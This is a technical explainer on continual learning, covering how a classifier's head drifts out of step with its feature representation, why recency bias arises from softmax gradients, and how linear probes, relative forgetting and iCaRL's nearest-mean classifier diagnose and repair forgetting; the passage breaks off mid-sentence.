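# Separating the classifier head from the representation in continual learning, and recovering the head after drift

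## The last layer of a classifier and what continued training does to it

A neural network classifier, such as one that sorts photographs by kind of animal, has two parts. All the layers before the last turn the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The last layer turns that vector into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Continual learning trains one network on data that arrives in stages, and its oldest problem is that accuracy on early classes collapses once training moves on to later ones. After this collapse, which researchers often describe as lost knowledge, the feature vectors may still separate the old classes quite well while the last layer turns them into the wrong scores. In that case, fitting a new last layer restores accuracy on the old classes, and it takes little compute because the layer is small.

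### Body, head and logits

Write $z = f(x)$ for the feature vector that the body $f$, meaning all layers before the last, computes from an input $x$. Papers also call the body the backbone or the feature extractor. The last layer, the head, holds a matrix $W$ with one row $w_k$ for each class $k$, and one bias $b_k$ per class. It computes

$$o_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

and the network predicts the class with the largest $o_k$ (the argmax rule). The raw score $o_k$ is the logit of class $k$. During training a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{o_k} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$.

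The head is much smaller than the rest of the network. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights in its body, and a 100-class head adds about 51,000.

A second way to write the logit, which Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use to explain what goes wrong, is

$$o_k = \|w_k\| \, \|z\| \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the row and the feature vector. The length of $z$ is the same for every class, so it cannot favour one over another. What decides is the direction of each row, its length (its norm) and its bias. Ideally direction does most of the work. A row that has grown long raises its class's logit on every input that points even roughly its way, and a large bias raises it on every input whatsoever.

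### Forgetting, and three settings for measuring it

Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that a network trained on a new task would forget the old one only mildly, since the effects of many small weight changes on earlier learning might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) then trained small networks on one set of data after another and saw drastic forgetting after very little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than in people. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so a lack of capacity is not the reason. In industry the common answer is still to retrain from scratch on all the data, at considerable cost.

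A less demanding defence is replay, which mixes a few stored examples of old classes (called exemplars, or a replay buffer) into training on the new ones. The memory is usually small. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) stores 2,000 images for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes with 500 training images each. If the classes arrive in five equal blocks of training data, called tasks, then by the last task each old class has 25 stored images, while each new class has 500 training images.

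The problem's difficulty also depends on what the network has to work out at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings, which most later work has adopted. One of its benchmarks splits MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. The accuracies below are averages over all five tasks.

| Setting | Question at test time | Head | Trained task by task | Trained on all data at once |
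|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the task: is it the first or second digit of this pair? | One per task | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Task unknown: is it the first or second digit of its pair? | One, with two outputs that all tasks share | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Task unknown: which of the ten digits is it? | One, with a row for each class | 19.9% | 97.9% |

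A network that is always right on the last pair of digits and always wrong on the other four pairs scores 20%, so the class-incremental network has in effect stopped predicting anything except 8 and 9. In the domain-incremental case, a network that is always right on the last pair and guesses at random on the rest would score 60%.

The task-incremental result isolates a different problem. In that setting, only the current task's outputs are active, so an old task's head receives no gradient while later tasks train. The missing 12 points must be due to the body, whose features changed while the old head stayed fixed.

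In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same and the inputs change, as when a camera or the lighting changes. The head causes the most trouble in class-incremental learning, where a single argmax compares the scores of rows that were trained at different times and against different classes. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), which named this setting, requires a method to learn from a stream in which classes appear at different times, to provide a competitive classifier for all classes seen so far at any moment, and to keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly.

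### A row makes sense only in the current coordinates

The lower layers of an image network detect things like edges and textures, which almost any task can use. Higher layers are more specific to the task. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a shared body and a separate head for each set of classes. They then reset blocks of layers to the values they had before training on the second set. Resetting the highest layers recovered much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number of the lowest layers. They did not reset the output heads, so the result concerns the top layers of the body.

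The head is the most specialised layer. Each row serves one class, and its weights are meaningful only relative to the features that the body currently produces. If further training turns every feature vector $z$ into $Mz$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, then replacing each row $w_k$ with $w_k M^{-1}$ restores the old logits, because $w_k M^{-1} M z = w_k z$. Infinitely many pairs of body and head therefore compute the same function, and the loss on new data does not favour the pair to which the old rows belong.

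A small example has two features and two classes. Cats have feature vectors near $(2, 0)$ and dogs near $(0, 2)$. The head's rows are $w_{cat} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{dog} = (0, 1)$, with no biases. A cat gets a cat logit of about 2 and a dog logit of about 0, a dog gets the reverse, and accuracy is 100%. If training on other classes then swaps the two coordinates but leaves the head unchanged, cats land near $(0, 2)$ and dogs near $(2, 0)$. A cat's logits are now about 0 for cat and 2 for dog, so the network labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and accuracy falls to 0%.

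But the two groups of points are exactly as far apart as before. Refitting the head on a few labelled cats and dogs gives $w_{cat} = (0, 1)$ and $w_{dog} = (1, 0)$, which restores 100% accuracy without changing the body.

Davari and colleagues (2022) show in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that permuting the features that feed the heads produces total forgetting by the standard measures, although the features are no less useful. They therefore measure forgetting with a linear probe, a fresh linear head trained on the frozen features.

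Drift in real networks falls somewhere between this swap and a case where cats and dogs both move to $(1, 1)$, so that no head can tell them apart. Łapacz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, with the 2,000 stored images, and classified the test images twice from the same features. The trained head reached 25.5% accuracy, while a rule that picks the class with the closest average feature vector reached 38.8%. The 13-point gap measures how poorly the head used its features, but it isn't an improvement readily available in practice, because they computed those averages from all the training data, which a real continual learner no longer has.

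Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of text-classification tasks and then retuned only the output layer. This closed 96 to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together, provided the earlier training had used replay or distillation (training a model to reproduce the outputs of an earlier version of itself or of another model). After plain sequential training, it closed about three quarters of the gap. Because the procedure may adapt the head before each task's evaluation, these figures show how much is recoverable, and a deployed model would be less accurate. The remaining quarter suggests that the body does lose something without replay or distillation.

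### Three causes, and rows of unequal length

Lesort and colleagues name three effects that can ruin the output layer. They are easy to tell apart with the cats and dogs.

Weight modification occurs when the optimiser changes the cat row during later training even though the data contain no cats. Interference can occur when a new class has features close to those of an old one. For example, if wolves arrive after dogs, the wolf row is trained without dogs in the data, so dogs may get high wolf logits even if the dog row has not changed. Projection drift is Lesort and colleagues' name for change in the features of the same input over training, which most other papers call representation drift. The coordinate swap involves only projection drift.

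To study the head without feature drift, Lesort and colleagues froze a pretrained body and compared different kinds of head on the fixed features. Blocking updates to the head's rows for absent classes helped when each task brought new classes, but helped little and sometimes hurt when tasks brought new examples of known classes.

*Class-incremental learning*, a survey by Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), lists four causes of forgetting. The first two are weight drift and activation drift, which are changes in the network's weights and in its layers' outputs. The third is recency bias, the tendency to predict classes from the latest task, which arises largely in the head. The fourth is inter-task confusion, which arises when classes from different tasks are never trained together. For example, a network body that learned to tell cats from dogs, and later cars from trucks, never had to learn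 what separates a cat from a truck. Refitting the head cannot help if the features needed for that distinction never formed.

The most visible change in the head is that its rows become unequal in size. Lesort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, and by the end the rows and biases of the last two classes clearly differed from the rest. Unequal size can cause misclassification. Suppose a cat image has a feature vector of length 1, whose cosine is 0.9 with the cat row and 0.5 with a newer row. If both rows have length 1, the cat class scores 0.9 and the newer class 0.5. If the newer row has length 2, the newer class scores 1.0 and the image is misclassified, even though its feature vector is still better aligned with the cat row.

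Researchers disagree on how much the bias terms contribute. Wu and colleagues (2019) got good results in *Large Scale Incremental Learning* by rescaling and shifting the logits of the new classes after training. Lesort and colleagues found no improvement from removing the bias terms and suspect that the effect depends on the task.

Unequal class counts alone can make the norms of the head's rows unequal, even without a sequence of tasks. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks on all classes at once, using data where some classes had over a thousand images and others had five. Classes with more images had rows with larger norms, and retraining the head with equal sampling of classes evened them out. Continual learning makes the class counts about as unequal as they can be.

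### The gradient on a single row

The usual training loss for an example of class $y$ is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$L = -o_y + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}.$$

Differentiate with respect to one logit $o_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{o_k} / \sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is $p_k$. Since $o_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, the derivative of the logit with respect to its row is simply $z$, and so

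$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - 1[k = y]) \, z$$

where $1[k = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Gradient descent moves against this. With learning rate $\eta$, the true class's row moves by $\eta (1 - p_y) z$ towards the feature vector, and every other row moves by $\eta p_k z$ away from it. The movements of all the rows add up to zero, so whatever the true class gains, the others lose between them.

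Liang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning*, and Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, trace recency bias to this formula. If a batch contains only new classes, an old class's row is never the true one, so the updates only push it away from the batch's features.

We return to the cats and dogs with their original features, and freeze the body so that the features don't drift. We then add foxes, with features at $(1, 1)$ and a fox row that starts at $(0, 0)$. The head would classify all three animals correctly if the cat and dog rows stayed the same and the fox row were $(0.75, 0.75)$. Instead, we train the head for two steps on foxes only, with a learning rate of 0.5.

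| | Logits for a cat, $z = (2, 0)$: cat, dog, fox | Logits for a fox, $z = (1, 1)$: cat, dog, fox |
|---|---|---|
| Before | **2.00**, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| After one step | **1.58**, −0.42, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.58, **0.84** |
| After two steps | 1.28, −0.72, **1.45** | 0.28, 0.28, **1.45** |

At the start, the head gives a fox probabilities of 0.42 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.16 for fox. So the cat and dog rows each move by 0.21 along $-(1, 1)$, and the fox row moves by 0.42 along $(1, 1)$. After this first step, the head classifies all three animals correctly. After the second, it classifies every cat and, by symmetry, every dog as a fox. The loss on foxes doesn't measure this damage, and more steps make it worse, because the probability of a wrong class never reaches exactly zero and so the rows keep moving.

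In the example, most of the harm came from the growth of the new row. The cat logit on a cat fell by 0.72, while the fox logit rose by 1.45. With a hundred old classes, each old row would change only a little, and the growth of the new row would cause nearly all the harm.

How much the update to an old class's row changes that class's logit on its own images depends on the features. A training step on an example with features $z$ changes the old logit on another input with features $z'$ by $-\eta p_k \, z \cdot z'$. If the body ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, no feature is negative, so $z \cdot z'$ is never negative and an old logit can only fall or stay the same. When features take both signs, as in most transformers, some old logits can rise.

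Ramasesh and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a network whose features stay frozen after the first task. The change in an old logit is at most proportional to the overlap between old and new features, so with no overlap there is no forgetting. This may help explain why, as *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports, old classes lose very unequal amounts of accuracy even when each has the same number of stored examples. Old classes that resemble the new ones would be the most likely to have heavy losses.

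Stored examples bring back some of the pulls, but too few. The gradient on a bias is the same formula without the $z$, that is $p_k - 1[k = y]$. Its average over the training mix is zero when the mean probability given to class $k$ equals that class's share of the mix. In the CIFAR-100 set-up above, the last task trains on 10,000 new images and 2,000 old ones, so the new classes make up five sixths of the training mix but only one fifth of the test set. This hardly matters for inputs that the features separate cleanly, but on ambiguous ones the head favours the new classes. On CIFAR-100 with 5,000 stored images, Liang and colleagues found that new classes had larger weights and larger logits than old ones, and that the gap grew with the number of tasks.

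Two experiments test the explanation by removing the supposed cause. Ahn and colleagues first trained on ImageNet in ten tasks of 100 classes with 10,000 stored images, and the model assigned most images from earlier tasks to classes from the latest one. They then computed the softmax separately for old and new classes, so that a new image exerts no force on any old row. Predictions became much more balanced without any later correction. But they also changed the batch composition and the distillation, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the separate softmax. Masana and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Training without stored examples, they found significantly less forgetting when the softmax ran only over the current task's classes than when it ran over all classes so far.

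The same error terms also change the body, because the gradient with respect to the features is $\sum_k (p_k - 1[k = y]) \, w_k$. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi et al., 2021) reports that the features of a new class tend to land near or between the clusters of old classes, and that under ordinary replay the old clusters then shift within a few updates. Restricting the loss on incoming images to the incoming classes largely prevented this shift. The errors in the head and the drift in the body therefore partly share a source, which is one reason they are hard to separate afterward.

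The damage can be very large on long task sequences. *STABLE* (2026) compares heads for L2P, a method that adapts a pretrained image model by learning small extra inputs, called prompts. On 100 tasks drawn from ImageNet-R, L2P's own linear head scored 34.4%, while a head built on class means scored 68.6%. On 50 tasks from CIFAR-100, they scored 63.7% and 85.3%. A steadily growing bias would produce a wider gap on the longer sequence, as seen here, but the two sequences also use different images.

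### Two meanings of "decoupled"

The literature uses "decoupled" for both a fault and a remedy. In *iCaRL*, Rebuffi and colleagues use it for the fault. The rows of the head are stored separately from the body, so whenever the body changes, every row must be updated too, or the outputs change uncontrollably. Their own classifier instead uses the average features of stored images, which can be recomputed with the current body.

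Kang and colleagues use "decoupling" to mean training the body and head together for 90 epochs (passes through the data), then freezing the body and retraining the head alone for 10 epochs, drawing equally from all classes. This works because unequal class counts turned out to do little harm to the features. Continual learning researchers have since adopted this sense of the word. *Critical Patch-Aware Sparse Prompting with Decoupled Training for Continual Learning* (2026) first trains prompts and classifier together on a subset of each image's patches, then freezes the prompts and tunes only the classifier on whole images. The mismatch in that case is between the partial images used in training and the full images used at test time, so it would arise even with a single task.

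*LCA* (2026) calls the fault a mismatch, which avoids the ambiguity, and describes how freezing can cause it. Many methods that start from a pretrained model freeze the rows of old classes to protect them from the pushes computed above. But the body keeps changing, so the frozen rows no longer fit the features they have to score.

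## Measuring whether the head or the representation has failed

A mismatched head and a body that has lost its features both produce low accuracy on old classes, but they need different repairs. In the cats-and-dogs example, accuracy falls to 0% if the two coordinates swap, and to about 50% if the features of both classes move to $(1, 1)$. A linear probe distinguishes the two cases because it reaches 100% after the swap but stays at 50% when both classes have the same features.

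### The procedure

Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $A^*_{ij}$ be the accuracy of a linear probe on the same task at the same point in training. The diagnosis takes four steps.

1. After each task, test the model on it to get $A_{jj}$, and save a copy of the body.
2. After later tasks, test the old task again with the model's own head to get $A_{ij}$.
3. Freeze the current body, train a linear probe on the old task's training data, and measure its accuracy on the old task's test images. This gives $A^*_{ij}$. Do the same with the saved bodies from just before and just after the task.
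4. Build a confusion matrix over all the classes so far. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the test images that fall there.

The probe in step 3 is the linear head that minimises the training loss on the old task while the body stays fixed:

$$W^*_{ij} = \arg\min_W \mathcal{L}(W f_i(X_j), Y_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is the body after task $i$, $X_j$ and $Y_j$ are the training images and labels of task $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues trained each CIFAR-100 probe for 20 epochs with random crops and flips. A nearest-mean classifier, with class means computed from all the old data, can serve as a second probe. The probe's training settings should be the same at every measurement, because better settings can raise its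 score by several points on identical features.

After the first of ten ten-class tasks, a class-incremental model picks among 10 classes, and after the last it picks among 100. This harder choice would lower its accuracy on the first task somewhat even if it forgot nothing. *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Masana et al., 2021) therefore uses cumulative accuracy, which is the model's accuracy after task $t$ on the classes of the first $k$ tasks together, when it can choose only among those classes. Cumulative forgetting is the model's best score on that fixed problem so far minus its current score.

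Another option is to let the model choose only among task $j$'s own classes, as Davari and colleagues do. That also keeps the problem fixed, but it hides recency bias entirely, because the model can't choose the latest classes. It makes sense to run both versions.

### Shallow and deep forgetting

The names for the two kinds of loss come from Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*. For task $j$ after training on task $i$,

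$$\text{shallow forgetting} = A_{jj} - A_{ij}$$

$$\text{deep forgetting} = A^*_{jj} - A^*_{ij}$$

(They subtract in the opposite order, so forgetting is negative in their paper.) The coordinate swap causes 100 points of shallow forgetting and no deep forgetting. The merger causes 50 points of each.

As the merger shows, shallow forgetting is the total drop in accuracy at the output, including any drop caused by the body. A new head could recover $A^*_{ij} - A_{ij}$, the difference in accuracy between the probe and the model's current head.

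Suppose a task has five classes, so guessing scores 20%, and both the model's own head and a probe score 90% just after the model is trained on it. Many tasks later, the model's own head scores 25%. The right repair depends on the probe's score at that point.

| Probe now | What to repair |
|---|---|
| 88% | The head. A new one could regain up to 63 points. |
| 30% | The body. A new head could regain 5 points at most. |
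| 72% | The head first, for up to 47 points. The other 18 need a better body. |

Repairing the body means either training it further on data that includes old examples, or going back to an earlier checkpoint and retraining with replay or distillation. Both take far more compute than refitting the last layer, so it is useful to check first whether the body needs repair.

Rerunning the same tests after a repair shows whether it worked. Replacing the head doesn't change the body, so the probe's score should stay the same while the score of the model's own head rises towards it. If the own head still scores well below the probe, the fault is still in the head, perhaps because there was too little data to refit it. After a repair to the body, the probe's score should rise. The rerun should include the latest task, since a head that shifts back towards old classes can lose accuracy on new ones.

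### Reading the confusion matrix

The confusion matrix also shows which classes the misclassified images are assigned to. Recency bias fills the columns for the newest classes with images from many unrelated old classes. Errors between particular pairs of similar classes are harder to interpret, since either the head or the features could be responsible.

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found both patterns at once. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They trained a network on 15 kinds of object and then on 5 more, without any defence against forgetting. The network then assigned most pixels of old classes either to the new classes or to "background", a class that this kind of task adds for anything without a label. The errors into new classes followed a pattern, with buses, cars and boats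 labelled as trains, and cows and horses as sheep.

To find out which of these errors came from the features, they froze the encoder (the early and middle layers), retrained the decoder (the last few layers) on all the classes, and rebuilt the matrix. They measured mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes. It rose from 8.8% to 28.0%, compared with 54.6% for a network trained on all the classes together, so retraining the decoder closed about two fifths of the gap. The broad bias towards background and new classes mostly disappeared, but the network still confused buses with trains, and cows, horses and sheep with one another. Separating those classes requires a better encoder.

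### What probes have found

Davari and colleagues ran the comparison on a large scale. They trained a VGG-16, an older image network, to 71.6% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They then continued training it on one smaller data set, comparing plain training with Learning without Forgetting, a distillation method that keeps the old head's outputs on the new images close to their original values.

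| Second data set | Method | ImageNet accuracy, own head | ImageNet accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Plain training | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| 200 bird species | Learning without Forgetting | 63.6% | 67.2% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | Plain training | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | Learning without Forgetting | 65.3% | 68.0% |

After the birds task, plain training lost about 21 points when measured with its own head, but only about 7 with a probe. Learning without Forgetting looks 13 points better than plain training when each is measured with its own head, but less than 3 points better with a probe, so most of its apparent advantage came from the old head still fitting the representation better.

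They then split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained a ResNet-18 on them in order. Accuracy on the first task was 82.2% just after training. By the end it had fallen to 20.8% with its own head, though a probe still reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide reached 21.2% with its own head and 70.5% with a probe. The extra width improved the features by almost 6 points, but own-head accuracy alone would suggest that it does almost nothing against forgetting.

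A probe can also be trained on any layer. In a two-task version of CIFAR-10, the accuracy of probes on the first five blocks of a ResNet changed by at most 1.3 points after training on the second task, while the accuracy of a probe on the last block fell by 5.7 points. Ramasesh and colleagues had compared the same blocks with a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1, and the last block scored 0.22. That index ignores rotations of the features but falls under other linear changes, including many that a new head could undo, so it can make harmless drift look like severe damage.

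All of this was in the task-incremental setting, so the probes only had to separate classes that had trained together.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) tested whether retraining the head restores lost accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, with no replay or other protection against forgetting, and accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. They then froze the body and trained a new linear head on the first task's data, which reached 0.415, or 76% of the original accuracy. Separate probes on the last block scored 0.616 just after the first task and 0.468 at the end, which is also 76%. Probes on the first two blocks did slightly better at the end than at the start.

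The experiment shows the effect clearly, but its exact size is doubtful. A score of exactly zero is worse than guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the old head was also choosing among later classes. The new head had only the first task's ten classes to choose from, so part of its gain came from an easier choice. The paper also gives the original accuracy as 0.630 in another table, which would make the recovery 66%. The new head and the final probe are both linear heads on frozen features from the end of the same body, yet they differ by 5 points, presumably because of how each was fitted. A probe score is therefore an estimate, usually slightly low, of what the best linear head could do.

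They also tried to recover the task without a new head by shifting all the network's weights toward the old solution, but accuracy stayed near chance.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, left the old readout alone and corrected the features instead. For the training images of an old task, they took the feature vector $h_t$ from the body just after that task and the vector $h_{t+s}$ from the body $s$ tasks later. They fitted a matrix $T$ and an offset $c$ to minimise the average of

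$$\| T h_{t+s} + c - h_t \|^2$$

Then they passed the translated features of test images to the probes they had trained just after the old task. If drift were exactly the invertible matrix $M$ of the previous section, the best $T$ would be $M^{-1}$ and the old probes would work as well as they did when they were trained.

A translation can't do better than the best new head, because

$$w_k \cdot (T h + c) + b_k = (w_k T) \cdot h + (w_k \cdot c + b_k)$$

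which is itself a linear head on the current features. What it adds is information about the kind of drift. A new head might succeed by using features that formed later, but the translation has to reconstruct the old ones.

On two-task sequences, a linear translation restored most of the lost probe accuracy for all four training methods tested, but restored all of it only for Learning without Forgetting. A simple nonlinear translation did not do significantly better. On ten tasks of 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, recovery stayed nearly constant under Learning without Forgetting but weakened as tasks accumulated under plain training and under DER++, which combines replay with distillation. DER++ was still more accurate than Learning without Forgetting when each used its own heads, so preserving the old outputs seems partly separate from keeping the drift linear.

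They also broke the features into thousands of finer visual patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a long list of mostly inactive units. None of the patterns they followed disappeared completely, although their test for complete loss was strict. Some patterns stayed easy to detect, while others became much harder to detect.

### How much of the surviving accuracy is memory

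Davari and colleagues concluded that the body forgets much less than the output, as did Trivedi and Melwani. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) object in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* that they are comparing two losses with different starting points.

Before a network trains on a task, its own head for that task has random weights and scores at chance. A probe does much better, because it gets to train on the task's data and because the body has already learned useful features from earlier tasks. The own head therefore has a lot to gain from the task and a lot to lose afterwards, while the probe has little of either. To correct for this, they divide the loss by the gain. In the notation used above, the own head's relative forgetting of task $j$ after training on task $i$ is

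$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{A_{jj} - A_{ij}}{A_{jj} - A_{j-1,j}}$$

and the same formula with $A^*$ in place of $A$ gives the probe's.

A value of 0 means that the model kept everything it gained from the task, and 1 means that it lost all of it.

In the third row of the five-class example, the own head fell from 90% to 25% and the probe from 90% to 72%. We can add invented scores from just before the task to this row.

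| | Just before | Just after | Long after | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own head | 20% | 90% | 25% | 65 points | 65/70 = 0.93 |
| Probe | 70% | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 18/20 = 0.90 |

In absolute terms the body did far better than the head. In relative terms both lost nearly everything that the task had taught them.

Hess and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They divided MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes of photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes and trained networks on 19 of them in order, without protection against forgetting. Except for the first few tasks, the relative loss was at least as large for the probe as for the network's own head. Replacing the probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier gave similar results.

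The first few tasks are an exception because the network first learns common features during them. An untrained network has no useful features, so the gain credited to the first task includes all the general features it teaches, such as edges and textures. Later tasks keep reinforcing these features, so the probe's score on the first task holds up. This matters for the earlier evidence, because Trivedi and Melwani tested only the first task, and most of Davari and colleagues' CIFAR-100 figures are also for that task.

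To separate memory from relearning, Hess and colleagues trained a control model on the same sequence with task $j$ left out. The control can't remember the task, so whatever a probe achieves on it must come from other tasks. They computed

$$EXC_{i,j} = A^*_{ij}(\text{full model}) - A^*_{ij}(\text{control})$$

Just after training on task $j$, the full model led by 12 to 23 points across the first nine tasks. By the end of the sequence, the lead was 0.1 to 2.3 points, too small, given the errors, to tell whether any real difference remained. On these images, a probe then performed about as well on an old task when the body had never trained on it.

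I think this objection succeeds against the claim that the body retains features from old tasks, but it weakens the case for a new head much less. If a probe reaches 72%, then a linear head with that accuracy exists, and using it raises accuracy by 47 points whether its features survived from the old task or came from later ones.

The objection does count against leaving the body unprotected. Hess and colleagues stored a copy of the body after every task and trained a probe on the joined feature vectors of all the copies. This ensemble learns exactly as the plain model does but forgets nothing. On a task that neither had trained on, the ensemble scored 37 points higher than an untrained network, while the plain model scored 25 points higher. The ensemble's advantage persisted when they reduced the size of its longer feature vector. Forgetting in the body therefore also slows the build-up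 of features that would help with new tasks.

Some methods did better on the control test. Learning without Forgetting kept some information specific to the old task, which fits the finding that its drift is almost entirely linear. Replay with 20 stored images per class had lower relative forgetting than plain training, but it learned each task less well in the first place.

Relative forgetting becomes unstable when the gain from learning a task is small. If a probe on a strong body scores 88% before a task, 90% just after it and 88% later, the relative loss is 1.0 although the model lost only 2 points. It is best to report both the relative and the absolute loss, along with a control model if the compute allows.

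A control is also essential when the aim is to make a model forget. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) found in *Erased, but Not Gone* that several methods for deleting a class cut the accuracy of the model's own head on that class to about 0%, while a probe still reached 70 to 83%. A probe on a model that had never seen the class reached 45%.

### Limits of the probe

A probe for CIFAR-100 trains on 500 images per old class, while a learner with 2,000 stored images has only about 20 to 25 per class for refitting its head. Apart from fitting errors, the probe's score is an upper bound on what a new linear head could reach, and the learner may be unable to find a head that good with its stored images. The gap between the probe's score and what the learner can reach may be large, since Lanzillotta and colleagues report that a small memory is enough to keep old classes separable, but that the learner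 needs a much larger one to train a good head of its own.

It also helps to train the probe a second time on the stored examples alone. The gap between the score of the model's own head and this probe's score is roughly what refitting the head could gain today. The gap between this probe's score and the full probe's score is what more data, or a better way of using the data, might add.

Probing one task at a time also can't detect inter-task confusion. Suppose the first task is to tell red circles from blue circles, and the second is to tell red squares from blue squares. Colour is enough for each task, so nothing in training requires the body to encode shape. Probes on each task alone would score 100%. But a probe that has to choose among all four classes would score about 50%, even with no forgetting, because the features don't distinguish circles from squares.

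Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured how much such cross-task features matter. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with replay, using either one softmax over all the classes so far, which pushes the body to separate classes from different tasks, or a separate softmax for each task, which doesn't. In both cases they then froze the body and refitted the head on a balanced memory of all the classes, so that recency bias would not distort the comparison.

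| Tasks | Stored images per class | Softmax over all classes | Separate softmax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 10 | Largest memory | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| 20 | Largest memory | 67.0% | 51.8% |

With the largest memory, the separate softmax was still 10 points worse on ten tasks and 15 points worse on twenty, and forgetting and a shortage of old data can't explain much of that gap. The gap arises because the separate softmax, which Ahn and colleagues used to counter recency bias, no longer trains the body to tell old classes from new ones. With only five stored images per class, that training signal was too weak to help anyway.

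The effect doesn't depend on new classes. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) call the benefit of seeing data together co-observation. In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, they trained a network to tell odd from even on clean images, and then small from large on noisy ones. The test was to tell odd from even on noisy images, which requires something from each task. An ensemble of saved bodies, which forgets nothing, did better than plain sequential training, and a model trained on both data sets together did better still.

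In their main experiments, they randomly divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet into four chunks, so that every chunk had the same classes and the same kind of images. They trained on the chunks in order and then fitted a probe on all the data. The ensemble again scored below a model that could revisit every earlier chunk. They used random chunks to show that the effect is general, and did not test pairs of classes from different tasks. The evidence for such pairs comes from the table above and Kalb and Beyerer's results on buses and trains.

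To detect the problem, one can train the probe on all the classes at once and compare it with the same probe on a jointly trained model. If the remaining errors are mostly between classes from different tasks, the body needs training that mixes those classes. Replay does this, but a small memory may not be enough. In the experiments with random chunks, replay needed about 15% of the earlier data to match the ensemble. With 30%, it closed half of the remaining gap to the model that could revisit everything.

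## Replacing the head with class means: iCaRL and nearest-mean classification

Twenty stored images per old class are usually too few to train a good linear head, but they can give a fair estimate of the class's average feature vector. A nearest-mean classifier needs only these averages. It assigns each input to the class with the closest mean, so it has no head to train. Mensink and colleagues used this rule in 2012 to add classes to a classifier with fixed features. Rebuffi and colleagues adapted it to a body that keeps training, in a method called iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning), which researchers still use as a baseline in 2026.

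### One full update

Suppose CIFAR-100 arrives ten classes at a time and the memory has room for $K = 2{,}000$ images, as in one of Rebuffi and colleagues' benchmarks. After five steps, the memory contains 40 images from each of 50 classes. When ten new classes arrive with 500 images each, iCaRL does the following.

1. It combines the 5,000 new images and the 2,000 stored ones into one training set.
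2. It runs the current network on all 7,000 images and saves the outputs for the 50 old classes.
3. It adds ten rows to the head and trains the whole network for 70 epochs. The loss combines classification on the new classes with distillation on the old ones.
4. There are now $t = 60$ classes, so each may keep $K/t$ images, which is 33. iCaRL cuts the list of each old class from 40 images to 33 by dropping the last seven.
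5. It picks 33 images from each new class by a procedure called herding, and deletes the rest of the new data.

To classify a test image, iCaRL passes the stored images of every class through the new body, averages the feature vectors of each class, and picks the class whose average is closest to the test image's feature vector. It uses the head only to train the body.

iCaRL's head turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no output with a sigmoid, $g_k = 1 / (1 + e^{-o_k})$. For one training image the loss is

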